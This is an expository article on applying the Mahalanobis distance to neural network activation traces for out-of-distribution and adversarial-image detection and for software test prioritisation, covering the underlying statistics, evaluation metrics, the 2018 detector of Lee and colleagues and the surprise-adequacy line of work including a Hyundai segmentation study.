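# Mahalanobis distance on neural network activations in software testing and out-of-distribution detection

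## Activations, novelty scores and the Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from a cloud of points, allowing for how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. Statisticians have used it since the 1930s. Around 2018, to detect inputs unlike the training data, machine learning researchers began to compute it on the numbers that a neural network produces on the way to its answer. In 2020, software testing researchers began to use it on the same kind of values, as a faster replacement for other scores of how "surprising" a test input is.

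### Layers and activation traces

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. It processes the input through a sequence of layers, each made up of units called neurons. A neuron applies a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, producing a single number called its activation. Training adjusts the weights so that the final output agrees with the labels of the training examples.

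The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A single linear step turns the activations of the last hidden layer into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. For example, logits of 5, 2 and 1 become 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

These percentages add up to 100 for any input, so a classifier of ten digits has no output that means "none of the ten". In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which assigned the top digit an average probability of 91%. They partly attribute this to the exponential, which magnifies small differences between logits. This is one reason to examine the activations themselves,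 a step earlier.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023), in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, use the term "activation trace" for the vector of activation values that a chosen set of neurons produces for one input. Machine learning papers call this a feature vector. If the chosen layer has 512 neurons, every input becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space, and the training set becomes a cloud of such points. A trace could cover the whole network, but it usually covers one layer or a few. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, give as reasons that later layers handle the higher-level features of the input and that shorter traces need less time and memory. A novelty score is any rule that compares a new trace with the training cloud and returns one number, larger for less familiar inputs.

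### What testers and operators want from a score

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, divides testing into offline testing, before a model goes into service, and online testing afterwards, which includes monitoring the model as it runs. Novelty scores can be used in both.

A tester working offline often has more inputs than anyone can check. Cameras and users supply millions of images, and programs can generate more, but a person has to provide the correct answer before an image can be used as a test. Weiss and Tonella point out that labelling is then the main expense, so the inputs most likely to expose errors should be labelled first. The tester also wants to know whether a test set is adequate, meaning varied enough for a pass to be meaningful. Structural coverage, the standard measure of how much of an ordinary program's code the tests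 execute, works poorly for neural networks because their behaviour depends on their weights, and one run executes much the same code as any other. Kim and colleagues propose instead that a good test set should range from inputs close to the training data to inputs far from it, but not so far that they are irrelevant, as a traffic sign would be to a classifier of animal photographs.

The operator's problem comes later and allows less time. When an input arrives, nobody knows the right answer, and the system must either act on the network's output or hand the case to someone else. Hendrycks and Gimpel give the example of a medical diagnosis model that classifies with high confidence when it should flag a difficult case for a doctor. The operator needs a score for each input and a warning whenever the score exceeds a threshold. An input that should trigger the warning is usually called out-of-distribution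 (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training data.

### The distance

A simple way to score a trace is to measure its Euclidean distance from the center of the training traces. This treats all directions alike, but activations seldom spread equally in every direction. Some neurons vary a lot from input to input, others hardly vary, and many rise and fall together.

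The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis met the same difficulty with measurements of people. McLachlan, in *Mahalanobis Distance*, says he first proposed the distance in 1930, in studies of likeness between racial groups. Later authors cite his 1936 paper, *On the generalized distance in Statistics*. The distance was originally used to compare two groups. For two bell curves with means 0 and 1, it is 1 if both have variance 1, but 2 if both have variance ¼, because the narrower curves overlap less.

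For a single point and a cloud, the calculation needs two summaries of the cloud. The mean μ is the vector of average activations, one entry per neuron. The covariance matrix Σ is a square table with each neuron's variance on the diagonal and, elsewhere, the covariance of each pair: the average product of the two neurons' deviations from their own means. A positive covariance indicates that two neurons tend to be high together. The Mahalanobis distance of a trace x is

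D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. When the neurons are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, the inverse changes nothing and D is the Euclidean distance.

An example with two neurons shows what the inverse covariance matrix does when activations are correlated. Let the mean be (0, 0), both variances 1 and the covariance 0.9, so that the cloud of points is a narrow band along the diagonal where the two activations are equal. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (a, b) from the mean is then (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 0.8 / 0.19 = 4.21 and 15.2 / 0.19 = 80, which give distances of 2.05 and 8.94. Each activation is two standard deviations from its mean in both points, but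 (2, −2) is much farther away in Mahalanobis distance because one neuron is almost never low in this cloud when the other is high.

Points at a given Mahalanobis distance from the centre form an ellipse (an ellipsoid in more dimensions), whereas points at a given Euclidean distance form a circle. In the example, the ellipse for distance 1 extends 1.38 from the centre along the band and 0.32 across it. De Maesschalck, Jouan-Rimbaud and Massart (2000), in *The Mahalanobis distance*, draw both kinds of contour around 20 simulated points. Two of these points have similar Euclidean distances from the centre, 2.35 and 2.41, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.21 and 0.95.

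Directions of small variance count most in the Mahalanobis distance. If the coordinates are rotated to run along the axes of the ellipse, the correlations vanish, and the squared distance is the sum, over the axes, of the squared displacement along each axis divided by the variance along it. The example has variance 1.9 along the band and 0.1 across it, so a step across the band adds 19 times as much to the squared distance as an equal step along it. This weighting is reasonable because a departure in a direction where the data rarely vary is strong evidence of novelty. But it also makes the score sensitive to errors in estimating small variances. If a small sample had led to an estimate of 0.01 instead of 0.1 for the variance across the band, the distance of (2, −2) would have risen from 8.9 to 28. If the variance in some direction is exactly zero, the covariance matrix has no inverse. De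 Maesschalck and colleagues warn that this happens when some variables duplicate others or when there are fewer observations than variables.

If we also assume that the cloud follows a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution, the density at a point depends only on D, so ranking inputs by distance from the mean is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are. The squared distance then follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, where d is the number of dimensions, because after the rotation and rescaling it is a sum of d squared, independent, standard normal variables. Ecologists, who use the distance to map where a species can live, long used d − 1 degrees of freedom instead. Etherington (2019), in *Mahalanobis distances and ecological niche modelling*, traced the error to a 1993 paper and showed on 200 simulated sightings of an invented plant that using d recovers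 the true habitat suitability almost perfectly, while using d − 1 underestimates it.

The chi-squared property converts distances into probabilities. In two dimensions, 12% of the points from the example's distribution lie farther out than (2, 2), while about four in a billion billion lie farther out than (2, −2). How unusual a given distance is also depends on the number of dimensions, d, because the average squared distance equals d. In a layer of 512 neurons with Gaussian activations, nearly every familiar input would lie between 20 and 25 from the mean, distances that would be astronomically rare in two dimensions. Scores from layers of different widths therefore need to be converted to probabilities before they are compared, and Etherington recommends this conversion as a general habit. The conversion assumes that activations are Gaussian, which training a network does not guarantee,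 and McLachlan notes that the chi-squared distribution is only an approximation when the mean and covariance are estimated from the sample.

### AUROC and APFD

Researchers mostly judge a novelty score by how well it ranks inputs, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The two fields use different measures for this.

Detection papers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The area is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Suppose three unfamiliar inputs score 9, 6 and 3, and four familiar ones score 5, 4, 2 and 1. The 9 and the 6 are each higher than all four familiar scores, and the 3 is higher than two of them. The unfamiliar input therefore scores higher in 10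 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 83%. Scores assigned at random give 50%.

The noise experiment shows why the ordering of the probabilities matters more than their values. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the softmax probability separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, even though noise received a probability of 91%, because most real digits received even higher probabilities. However, the AUROC doesn't account for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If only 10 inputs in 10,000 are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs will raise about 500 false alarms for every nine or ten correct ones.

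Testing papers report the APFD, the average percentage of faults detected, a measure older than neural network testing. For a classifier each misclassified input counts as one fault. If n inputs stand in order and the m misclassified ones occupy positions p₁ to pₘ, then

APFD = 1 − (p₁ + … + pₘ) / (n·m) + 1 / (2n)

*Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) gives an example with 20 inputs, 5 of which reveal errors. A perfect ordering puts the errors in positions 1 to 5 and has an APFD of 87.5%. A random ordering averages 50%, and one with errors at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15 gets 72.5%. The highest possible APFD falls as errors become more common, so the paper divides each score by the score of the ideal ordering. This raises the third ordering to about 83% and the random one to about 57%. An APFD figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it has been divided in this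 way.

APFD and AUROC are closely related. If the AUROC is calculated with misclassified inputs in place of unfamiliar ones, and e is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies, then APFD = ½ + (1 − e)(AUROC − ½). The ordering above has an AUROC of 80%, so with e = ¼ its APFD is 72.5%. The two fields therefore differ less in how they calculate their scores than in what they count as a hit.

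### Unfamiliar and misclassified inputs

A network can classify an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. A scrawled digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is an ordinary member of the training distribution, but even a good network may get it wrong. A cartoon cat is unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs, but the network may well get it right. An airplane is unfamiliar to a classifier of cats and dogs, and none of the classifier's possible answers is right. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated error prediction and out-of-distribution detection as two problems. They used one score for both, but its success varied with the target. On film reviews, the score's AUROC was 82% for detecting the network's errors and 94% for detecting reviews from other sources. On newsgroup posts, it was 89% for errors and 75% for posts on topics left out of training.

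A large Mahalanobis distance is a property of the activation trace and only indirectly of the input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the dogs' traces fell among those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

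A tester who ranks inputs by distance therefore assumes that the network gets wrong the inputs far from its training data. This is reasonable, since Kim and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they added inputs with higher surprise scores. But a change that improves the detection of out-of-distribution inputs can make misclassifications harder to detect. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same network twice on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, first in the standard way and then with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at detecting images of handwritten digits as out-of-distribution, but worse at giving low confidence to its own mistakes on ordinary photographs. They propose using two scores, each with its own threshold, and accepting a prediction only if it passes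 both. Adding the out-of-distribution score clearly helped when the out-of-distribution images were very different from the training data, but helped only marginally when they were similar to it.

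## 2017–2018: a Gaussian model of hidden activations for detecting unfamiliar inputs

The first method described here was meant to detect adversarial images, which are ordinary images that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) suspected that such images produce unusual activation traces even when they look normal. To test this, they estimated how densely the training traces cluster around a new image's trace.

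### Kernel densities on the last hidden layer

Natural images take up a thin, curved region of the space of possible pixel values. Feinman and colleagues assumed that a meaningless alteration pushes an image off that region. They looked for the effect in the last hidden layer because deeper layers should straighten the region, which makes it easier to model.

Suppose the network assigns an input x to class t. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on the trace of every training input of class t and adds up the heights of all the bumps at the new trace:

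K(x) = sum over training inputs xᵢ of class t of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Here φ(x) is the activation trace of x, and the bandwidth σ sets the width of the bumps. Too small a σ leaves gaps in the estimate between neighbouring training points, and too large a σ blurs the shape of the cloud. The method assumes nothing about that shape, but it uses Euclidean distances and has to compare each new trace with every training trace of the predicted class.

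Feinman and colleagues attacked images of handwritten digits with the basic iterative method (BIM), which changes the pixels in many small steps, each in the direction that increases the network's error. As expected, the density under the true class fell during the attack and the density under the wrong class rose. The two usually crossed near the step at which the prediction changed.

An adversarial trace can also land very close to the cloud of the wrong class, where its density looks normal. For these cases, Feinman and colleagues added a second score, which measures how much the outputs vary when the network is run 50 times with randomly chosen neurons switched off. Each score can catch images that the other misses. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they continued one BIM attack well past misclassification. Only 4% of the resulting images had more variable outputs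 than the originals, but 98.8% had a lower density.

Logistic regression, which learns a weight for each score from labelled examples, combined the two scores into one detector. Its AUROC was 92.6% on handwritten digits, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The normal examples included images with random noise of the same size as the attacks, so the detector could not succeed just by detecting that an image had changed.

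### One mean per class and a shared covariance

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, July 2018) replaced the thousands of bumps with one Gaussian per class and the Euclidean distance with the Mahalanobis distance. The method takes an already trained network, runs the training set through it, collects the traces f(x) and computes two things from them.

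The first is the mean trace μ_c of each class c. The second is a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes, the tied covariance. To obtain it, one subtracts from every trace the mean of its own class, pools the remainders from all classes and computes their covariance. The score of a new input is then

M(x) = max over classes c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

M is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, so a high M indicates a familiar input. Using the nearest class makes sense because the classes form separate clusters. A single Gaussian around the overall mean would give that mean the highest familiarity score, even if no training trace lies there.

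Sharing the covariance matrix also helps when each class has few images. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and the last hidden layer of the ResNet (a common type of image classifier) that Lee and colleagues used has 512 neurons, so a covariance matrix estimated from one class alone would have no inverse. The shared matrix is estimated from all 50,000 training images.

One can also add a class to the model without retraining the network, by computing the class's mean and updating the covariance. Lee and colleagues tested this by starting with half of the CIFAR-100 classes and adding the others one by one. On a measure that balances accuracy on old and new classes, the Mahalanobis classifier reached 40.0%, compared with 32.9% for Euclidean distances and 32.7% for a softmax layer that they retrained as the classes arrived.

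### From Gaussian classes to the softmax

Lee and colleagues assumed that the traces of each class are Gaussian and that all classes share one covariance matrix. They based both assumptions on a link with the softmax function.

Write z for a trace and β_c for the share of inputs that belong to class c. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given z is β_c times the density of class c at z, divided by the sum of the same product over all classes. If class c is Gaussian with mean μ_c and covariance Σ, its density is a constant times the exponential of

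−½(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) = −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term on the right, −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z, doesn't depend on the class. Its exponential therefore appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. So does the constant, because it depends only on Σ. What remains is

P(c | z) = exp(w_cᵀz + b_c) / sum over classes k of exp(w_kᵀz + b_k)

with w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c. This is exactly the linear step and softmax at the end of a neural network classifier. The derivation needs the tied covariance. If each class had its own matrix Σ_c, the quadratic term would differ between classes and would not cancel, and the logits would no longer be linear in z.

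Statisticians call this model linear discriminant analysis. It is a generative classifier, meaning that it models how the data in each class are distributed and derives the class probabilities from those distributions. A softmax layer is a discriminative classifier, like logistic regression. Penn State's *Classification* describes logistic regression as estimating the class probabilities directly, without assuming any distribution for the inputs.

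### What the softmax leaves open

Lee and colleagues conclude from this link that the features of a trained network "might also follow the class-conditional Gaussian distribution". The word "might" is necessary because the derivation only shows that Gaussian classes lead to a softmax. A detector relies on the converse, that a softmax implies Gaussian classes, which does not follow.

Multiplying the density of every class by the same positive function h(z) leaves the class probabilities unchanged at every z, because h(z) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator of Bayes' rule and cancels, just as the quadratic term did. Each density can then be rescaled to integrate to 1 without changing the class probabilities, as long as the class shares are adjusted to match. The densities can therefore take almost any shape, so the same softmax layer is compatible with infinitely many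 sets of class densities, only some of which are Gaussian.

Economists had dealt with the same confusion four decades earlier. In *A Comment on Discriminant Analysis "Versus" Logit Analysis*, McFadden (1976) discussed models of choices, such as how people travel, that use the same formula as the softmax. He showed that combining this formula with any overall data density g(z) gives valid class densities, equal to P(c | z)·g(z) divided by the share of class c. If g is normal, the class densities are not normal. They are normal with a common covariance only if g is exactly their mixture, which McFadden thought unlikely in applications. For a case with two classes and a normal g, he found that discriminant analysis substantially underestimated the true coefficient.

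The distribution of activations can change a lot without changing the ideal softmax layer, as an example with one neuron shows. Suppose two equally common classes are Gaussian with means −1 and 1 and variance 1. An activation z then belongs to the upper class (mean 1) with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2z)). In a second population, activations are spread evenly between −5 and 5, and each is randomly assigned to a class using that same formula. The upper class's density now rises around 0 and is nearly flat from 2 to 5, instead of forming a bell curve. Between −5 and 5, the class probabilities are the same in both populations, so the same softmax layer is ideal for both.

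The two populations differ in which inputs are unusual, even though the softmax gives the upper class 99.97% at z = 4 in both. In the Gaussian population, activations near 4 are about 109 times rarer than those near 0, so a detector might reasonably flag them, but in the flat population the two are equally common.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on the factor that cancels, because that factor determines how rare a trace is overall. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) makes the same point about logits. Adding the same number to all of an input's logits leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged, and the paper uses this freedom to represent the density of the inputs. Li and colleagues argue that even the right density does not settle whether an input is more likely to come from some other distribution.

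The form of the softmax is not evidence that real traces are Gaussian. Training might still produce Gaussian classes for some other reason, and researchers have tested this directly since 2020. Later papers continue to use the assumption. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) quotes the "might" sentence as the method's core assumption and splits it into two parts, that each class is normally distributed and that all classes have the same covariance. *MahaVar* (2026) still starts from the original method's class means and tied covariance matrix.

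### Classification accuracy as evidence

Lee and colleagues offered evidence beyond the derivation. They argued that if the Gaussian model fits the traces, assigning each input to the class whose mean is nearest in Mahalanobis distance should be about as accurate as the softmax layer. That would be notable because generative classifiers trained from scratch usually do much worse than discriminative ones.

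On small images, the nearest-mean rule was mostly about as accurate as the softmax. With a 34-layer ResNet, it classified 94.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the softmax. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 77.9% and 78.1%, and on SVHN they were within a tenth of a point of each other. With DenseNet, another type of image classifier, the rule was 3.6 points less accurate than the softmax on CIFAR-100. For ResNets, the gap was also larger on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, than on small images. The rule reached 73.5% against 75.7% with a 101-layer ResNet, and 63.3% against 68.7% with an 18-layer one. Lee and colleagues point out that the gap was smaller for the network that fitted its training data better. They also plotted the CIFAR-10 traces in two dimensions and found ten clearly separate clusters.

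*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also takes the comparable accuracy as support for the assumptions. However, the test can't detect the problem described above, because the nearest-mean rule only compares distances to different class means, and the quadratic term zᵀΣ⁻¹z cancels in that comparison too. High accuracy shows that the means and the covariance matrix put the boundaries between classes in about the right places, but it is little evidence that the model gets the density right on either side of them.

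The flat population passes this test even though both classes are far from Gaussian. Its class means are at about −2.4 and 2.4, so the nearest-mean rule puts the boundary at 0, the same place as the softmax boundary. The two rules therefore agree on every input and have the same accuracy. Classes with distributions of many shapes can also form separate clusters in a plot.

Other evidence suggests that classification and detection depend on different parts of a trace. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, used the same kind of network and found that the distance works mainly because of directions with small variance, which are of little use for classification. So the distance can detect unfamiliar inputs well even if the argument for it fails, and its results have to be judged separately from that argument.

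### Perturbing the input and combining layers

Lee and colleagues added two techniques to the plain distance. One changes the image slightly before scoring it. The method finds the nearest class mean, calculates how the squared distance to it would respond to a change in each pixel, and then shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that reduces the distance:

x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of the squared distance with respect to x)

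The detector then uses the score of x′ instead of the score of x. Adversarial attacks use the same kind of step to make a network misclassify an image, but here the step makes every image look more familiar. This helps detection if the scores of familiar images rise more than those of unfamiliar ones. Lee and colleagues don't derive that they should, but in their experiments the step separated the two groups better. The idea came from ODIN, the strongest earlier detector, which shifts the pixels to raise the softmax probability of the predicted class. ODIN also divides the logits by a constant of up to 1,000 before applying the softmax, and uses the highest resulting probability as its score.

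The other technique combines scores from several layers. It computes class means, a tied covariance matrix and a score at the end of each block of the network. In layers whose activations form a grid over the image, it first reduces each channel to its average over all positions. The final score is a weighted sum of the layer scores, α₁M₁ + α₂M₂ + …, with weights fitted by logistic regression.

In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, earlier layers often detected unfamiliar photographs better than the last hidden layer did. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the more input-specific information that earlier layers retain. Using these layers is harder to justify, however, because the softmax acts only on the last hidden layer. Even if the derivation could be reversed, it would give no reason to expect Gaussian classes in earlier layers.

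The perturbation also slows scoring. Each layer has its own nearest class and gradient, so the network must process a separately perturbed copy of the image for each layer in the sum.

### Results on out-of-distribution images

To measure what each part contributes, Lee and colleagues trained the 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested whether it could detect SVHN's images of house numbers as unfamiliar. They set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, then measured the share of SVHN images it rejected.

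| Detector | SVHN images caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| Plain Mahalanobis distance, last hidden layer | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Distance with several layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| Distance with perturbed input | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Distance with both additions | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The plain distance was clearly better than Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax probability baseline, but it still missed 45.5% of the house numbers and did much worse than ODIN. With either addition alone, it outperformed ODIN. The full method improved on the softmax baseline by 64 percentage points, 22 from the Gaussian model of the last hidden layer and 42 from the additions. The differences in the AUROC column are much smaller because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would raise far too many false alarms.

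The full method also beat ODIN and the baseline in all 18 combinations that Lee and colleagues tried, which covered two types of network, three training sets and three sources of unfamiliar images for each training set. The largest gains were on CIFAR-100. With DenseNet, ODIN caught 41.2% of LSUN images (photographs of rooms, buildings and other scenes), while the full method caught 91.4%.

These results depend on how Lee and colleagues tuned the size of the perturbation and the weights of the layers. They used 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 out-of-distribution images from the same source as the test images. The detector for SVHN had therefore learned from labelled SVHN images which layers distinguish them from CIFAR-10. ODIN's settings had the same advantage, while the plain distance and the softmax baseline have nothing to tune. An operator who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input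 will arrive can't tune a detector this way.

Lee and colleagues acknowledged this problem and ran a second set of tests, tuning on adversarial versions of the familiar images instead of on out-of-distribution images. They made these with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes an image by one step in the direction that increases the network's error. This tuning requires no knowledge of the unfamiliar inputs. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the share of unfamiliar images their method caught fell from 96.4% to 75.8%. ODIN's share fell further, from 86.6% to 40.3%.

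The loss in detection varied widely. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, tuning on adversarial images lowered the share of LSUN scenes detected only from 98.9% to 98.1%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it lowered that share from 90.9% to 56.6%, and the share of SVHN images detected from 91.9% to 41.9%.

Under equal conditions, the distance still caught more unfamiliar inputs than ODIN and the baseline in every combination. Lee and colleagues also say that the distance tuned on adversarial images outperforms even ODIN tuned on out-of-distribution images. This holds in 15 of the 18 combinations they report. SVHN is the unfamiliar set in all three exceptions, including the comparison in the table, where ODIN's 86.6% is higher than the distance's 75.8%.

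In 2018, the Mahalanobis distance was the best detector on these datasets, but its most quoted figures depended on information that a deployed system would not have. For the main comparison, 75.8% is a fairer estimate than 96.4%, and the distance achieved 54.5% without any tuning.

### Results on adversarial images

Lee and colleagues also tested the distance on the problem Feinman and colleagues had studied, detecting inputs altered to cause errors. They compared it with a version of the earlier detector that combined kernel density with the highest softmax probability, instead of the original measure based on switching neurons off. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the kernel detector did worst against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a very small change that causes an error. On that attack, the kernel detector had an AUROC of 55.9%, close to chance, while the distance had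 one of 95.8%.

In a stricter test, the detectors were trained only on FGSM images and then tested on other attacks. On BIM images, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 98.9%. The kernel detector's AUROC was 16.2%, far below chance, so it usually rated attacked images as more normal than real ones. The softmax probability is a likely cause. A single FGSM step often leaves a network with low confidence, so a detector trained on FGSM images learns to treat low confidence as the sign of an attack. But BIM's many steps can make the network very confident in the wrong class.

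An attacker who knows about a detector can try to evade it, and Carlini and Wagner reported in 2017 that this was fairly easy with several earlier methods. Lee and colleagues tried one such attack on their own detector. With full access to the class means and the covariance matrix, they generated images by minimizing the distance to a chosen class. The network assigned these images to the chosen class although they looked like random noise, but the detector still distinguished them from real photographs better than competing detectors did. Lee and colleagues did not report the harder test of altering a real photograph to mislead the classifier and the detector at the same time.

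## 2018–2020: software testers adopt the distance to replace slower surprise scores

In August 2018, a month after Lee and colleagues published their detector, *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) introduced a way for software testers to measure how much each test input differs from a network's training data. The measure, surprise adequacy (SA), uses activation traces and has two versions, LSA and DSA, which both compare a new trace with the training traces one at a time. Two years later, this was too slow for a project with the carmaker Hyundai, so the researchers switched to the Mahalanobis distance.

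### Surprise instead of neuron counts

At the time, testers judged a test set by its neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input pushes above a fixed activation threshold. A finer measure, k-multisection neuron coverage, divides the range of values each neuron took during training into k buckets and counts how many buckets the test inputs reach.

Kim and colleagues objected that such counts reveal little about any single input. An input can fall into only one of each neuron's 1,000 buckets, so almost every input has the same coverage of 1/1,000. An input that pushes some neurons outside their usual range has slightly lower coverage, but the count doesn't record how far outside. A tester who can label only 100 images therefore can't use the count to choose them.

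SA gives each input a score. To judge a whole test set, the tester divides the range from zero to some upper bound into buckets, and the surprise coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one input. On handwritten digits, the ordinary test images covered 29.5% of the LSA buckets. Coverage rose to 62.0% as Kim and colleagues added images from five kinds of adversarial attack, while neuron coverage rose only from 42.7% to 45.5%. These percentages depend on the upper bound, which is needed because SA has no maximum. The researchers chose the bound by hand for each network, from 5 for a self-driving network to 2,000 for the digits.

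### LSA and DSA

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) extends the kernel density method of Feinman and colleagues. It estimates the density f(x) at the new trace from the training inputs that the network assigns to the same class as x, and takes the negative logarithm:

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) uses two Euclidean distances. The first, a, runs from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the predicted class. The second, b, runs from that training trace to the nearest training trace of any other class. Then

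DSA(x) = a / b

A trace at distance 3 from its nearest neighbour in its own class has a DSA of 0.5 if the nearest trace from another class is 6 away from that neighbour, but 1.5 if it is only 2 away. Calculating the ratio requires classes, so DSA doesn't suit a network that predicts a steering angle.

Both scores detected adversarial images well in some layers and badly in others. On Carlini and Wagner's attack against the digit classifier, LSA had an AUROC of 99.5% in the first activation layer and 38.0% in the last hidden layer, which is below chance. Kim and colleagues also made detection easier by fitting each detector on 1,000 examples of the attack before testing it on 9,000 more.

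They then used surprise to choose images for further training. They drew 100 adversarial images from either the lowest quarter of the surprise range or a wider range, trained the network on them, and measured its accuracy on all images from the same attack. The paper's headline improvement of 77.5% is relative. It compares accuracy of 15.6% with images from the lowest quarter to 27.7% with images from the full range, for DSA and one attack on the digit classifier. The full range gave the best result in 13 of 23 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, with the same attack and score, accuracy was lower with the full range (13.1%) than with the lowest quarter (14.9%).

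### Why the cost grows with the training set

LSA sums one kernel for every training trace of the predicted class. DSA measures the distance from the new trace to every training trace of that class, and then from the nearest of them to every training trace of the other classes. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) point out that the time for one input is therefore proportional to the size of the training set, and the total time to the product of the training and test set sizes. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, DSA requires 500 million distances.

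In 2018, Kim and colleagues limited the computation LSA needed by using a single layer and dropping every neuron whose variance was below 0.00001, reasoning that such neurons add little to a density estimate. The Mahalanobis distance, by contrast, gives the most weight to low-variance directions, and Kamoi and Kobayashi attribute most of its success to those directions.

The scores became popular although they were slow to compute. Weiss and colleagues found 83 papers that cited surprise adequacy by January 2021, 15 of which, including the Hyundai study, used it in experiments.

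### MDSA at Hyundai

In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Ju and colleagues (2020) worked with a network that Hyundai's research division had trained for semantic segmentation. Such a network labels every pixel of an image with a class, such as road, lane marking or vehicle, so that a self-driving car can locate what is around it.

Labels for this task are expensive because a person has to color in each object. Hyundai keeps its own costs confidential, so Kim and colleagues used Google Cloud's public price of $0.87 per segment. Images in their data have five to ten segments, and they assumed three people would label each image for reliability. At 24 frames per second, labeling one second of video costs roughly $300 to $600.

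The researchers in the Hyundai study hoped to label fewer images by finding those the network would probably handle correctly. LSA could rank the images, but the first training set had 16,549 images of 512 × 336 pixels, or about 2.8 billion pixels, each with its own trace. They therefore summarized the training traces by the mean and covariance matrix of each class. Feldt had already used the Mahalanobis distance in a 2012 paper on diagnosing software defects, written with different co-authors. The Hyundai study also cites Lee and colleagues' detector as a successful use of the distance on neural networks.

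Mahalanobis distance-based surprise adequacy (MDSA) is

MDSA(x) = √[(α(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S_c⁻¹ (α(x) − μ_c)]

where α(x) is the activation trace of x, c is its class, and μ_c and S_c are the mean and covariance matrix of the training traces of class c. Unlike in Lee and colleagues' method, each class has its own covariance matrix.

MDSA computes the means, the covariance matrices and their inverses only once. Scoring a trace then takes five elementary linear algebra operations and doesn't use the training traces. In their 2023 evaluation, Kim and colleagues report that the preparation takes time of order N·d² + d^2.373, where N is the number of training traces and d the number of values in each, and that scoring one trace takes time of order d². With 10,000 training traces of 64 values each, for example, MDSA needs about 4,100 multiplications per new trace. A kernel density needs at least 640,000,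 because it compares all 64 values with those of every stored trace.

The 2023 evaluation also states that traces in complex networks typically have more values than there are training inputs. Inverting the covariance matrix then takes up most of the computation during preparation, but a more basic problem is that the matrix has no inverse. Segmentation largely avoids this problem because every image supplies thousands of pixels.

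### One trace per pixel

The network's features have a lower resolution than the human labels. Its last feature layer divides the image into a 64 × 42 grid, with d features at each position. The network classifies these 2,688 positions, then enlarges the grid of class scores to 512 × 336 to give a prediction for each of 172,032 pixels. The labels exist only at the larger size, so most labelled pixels have no feature vector of their own.

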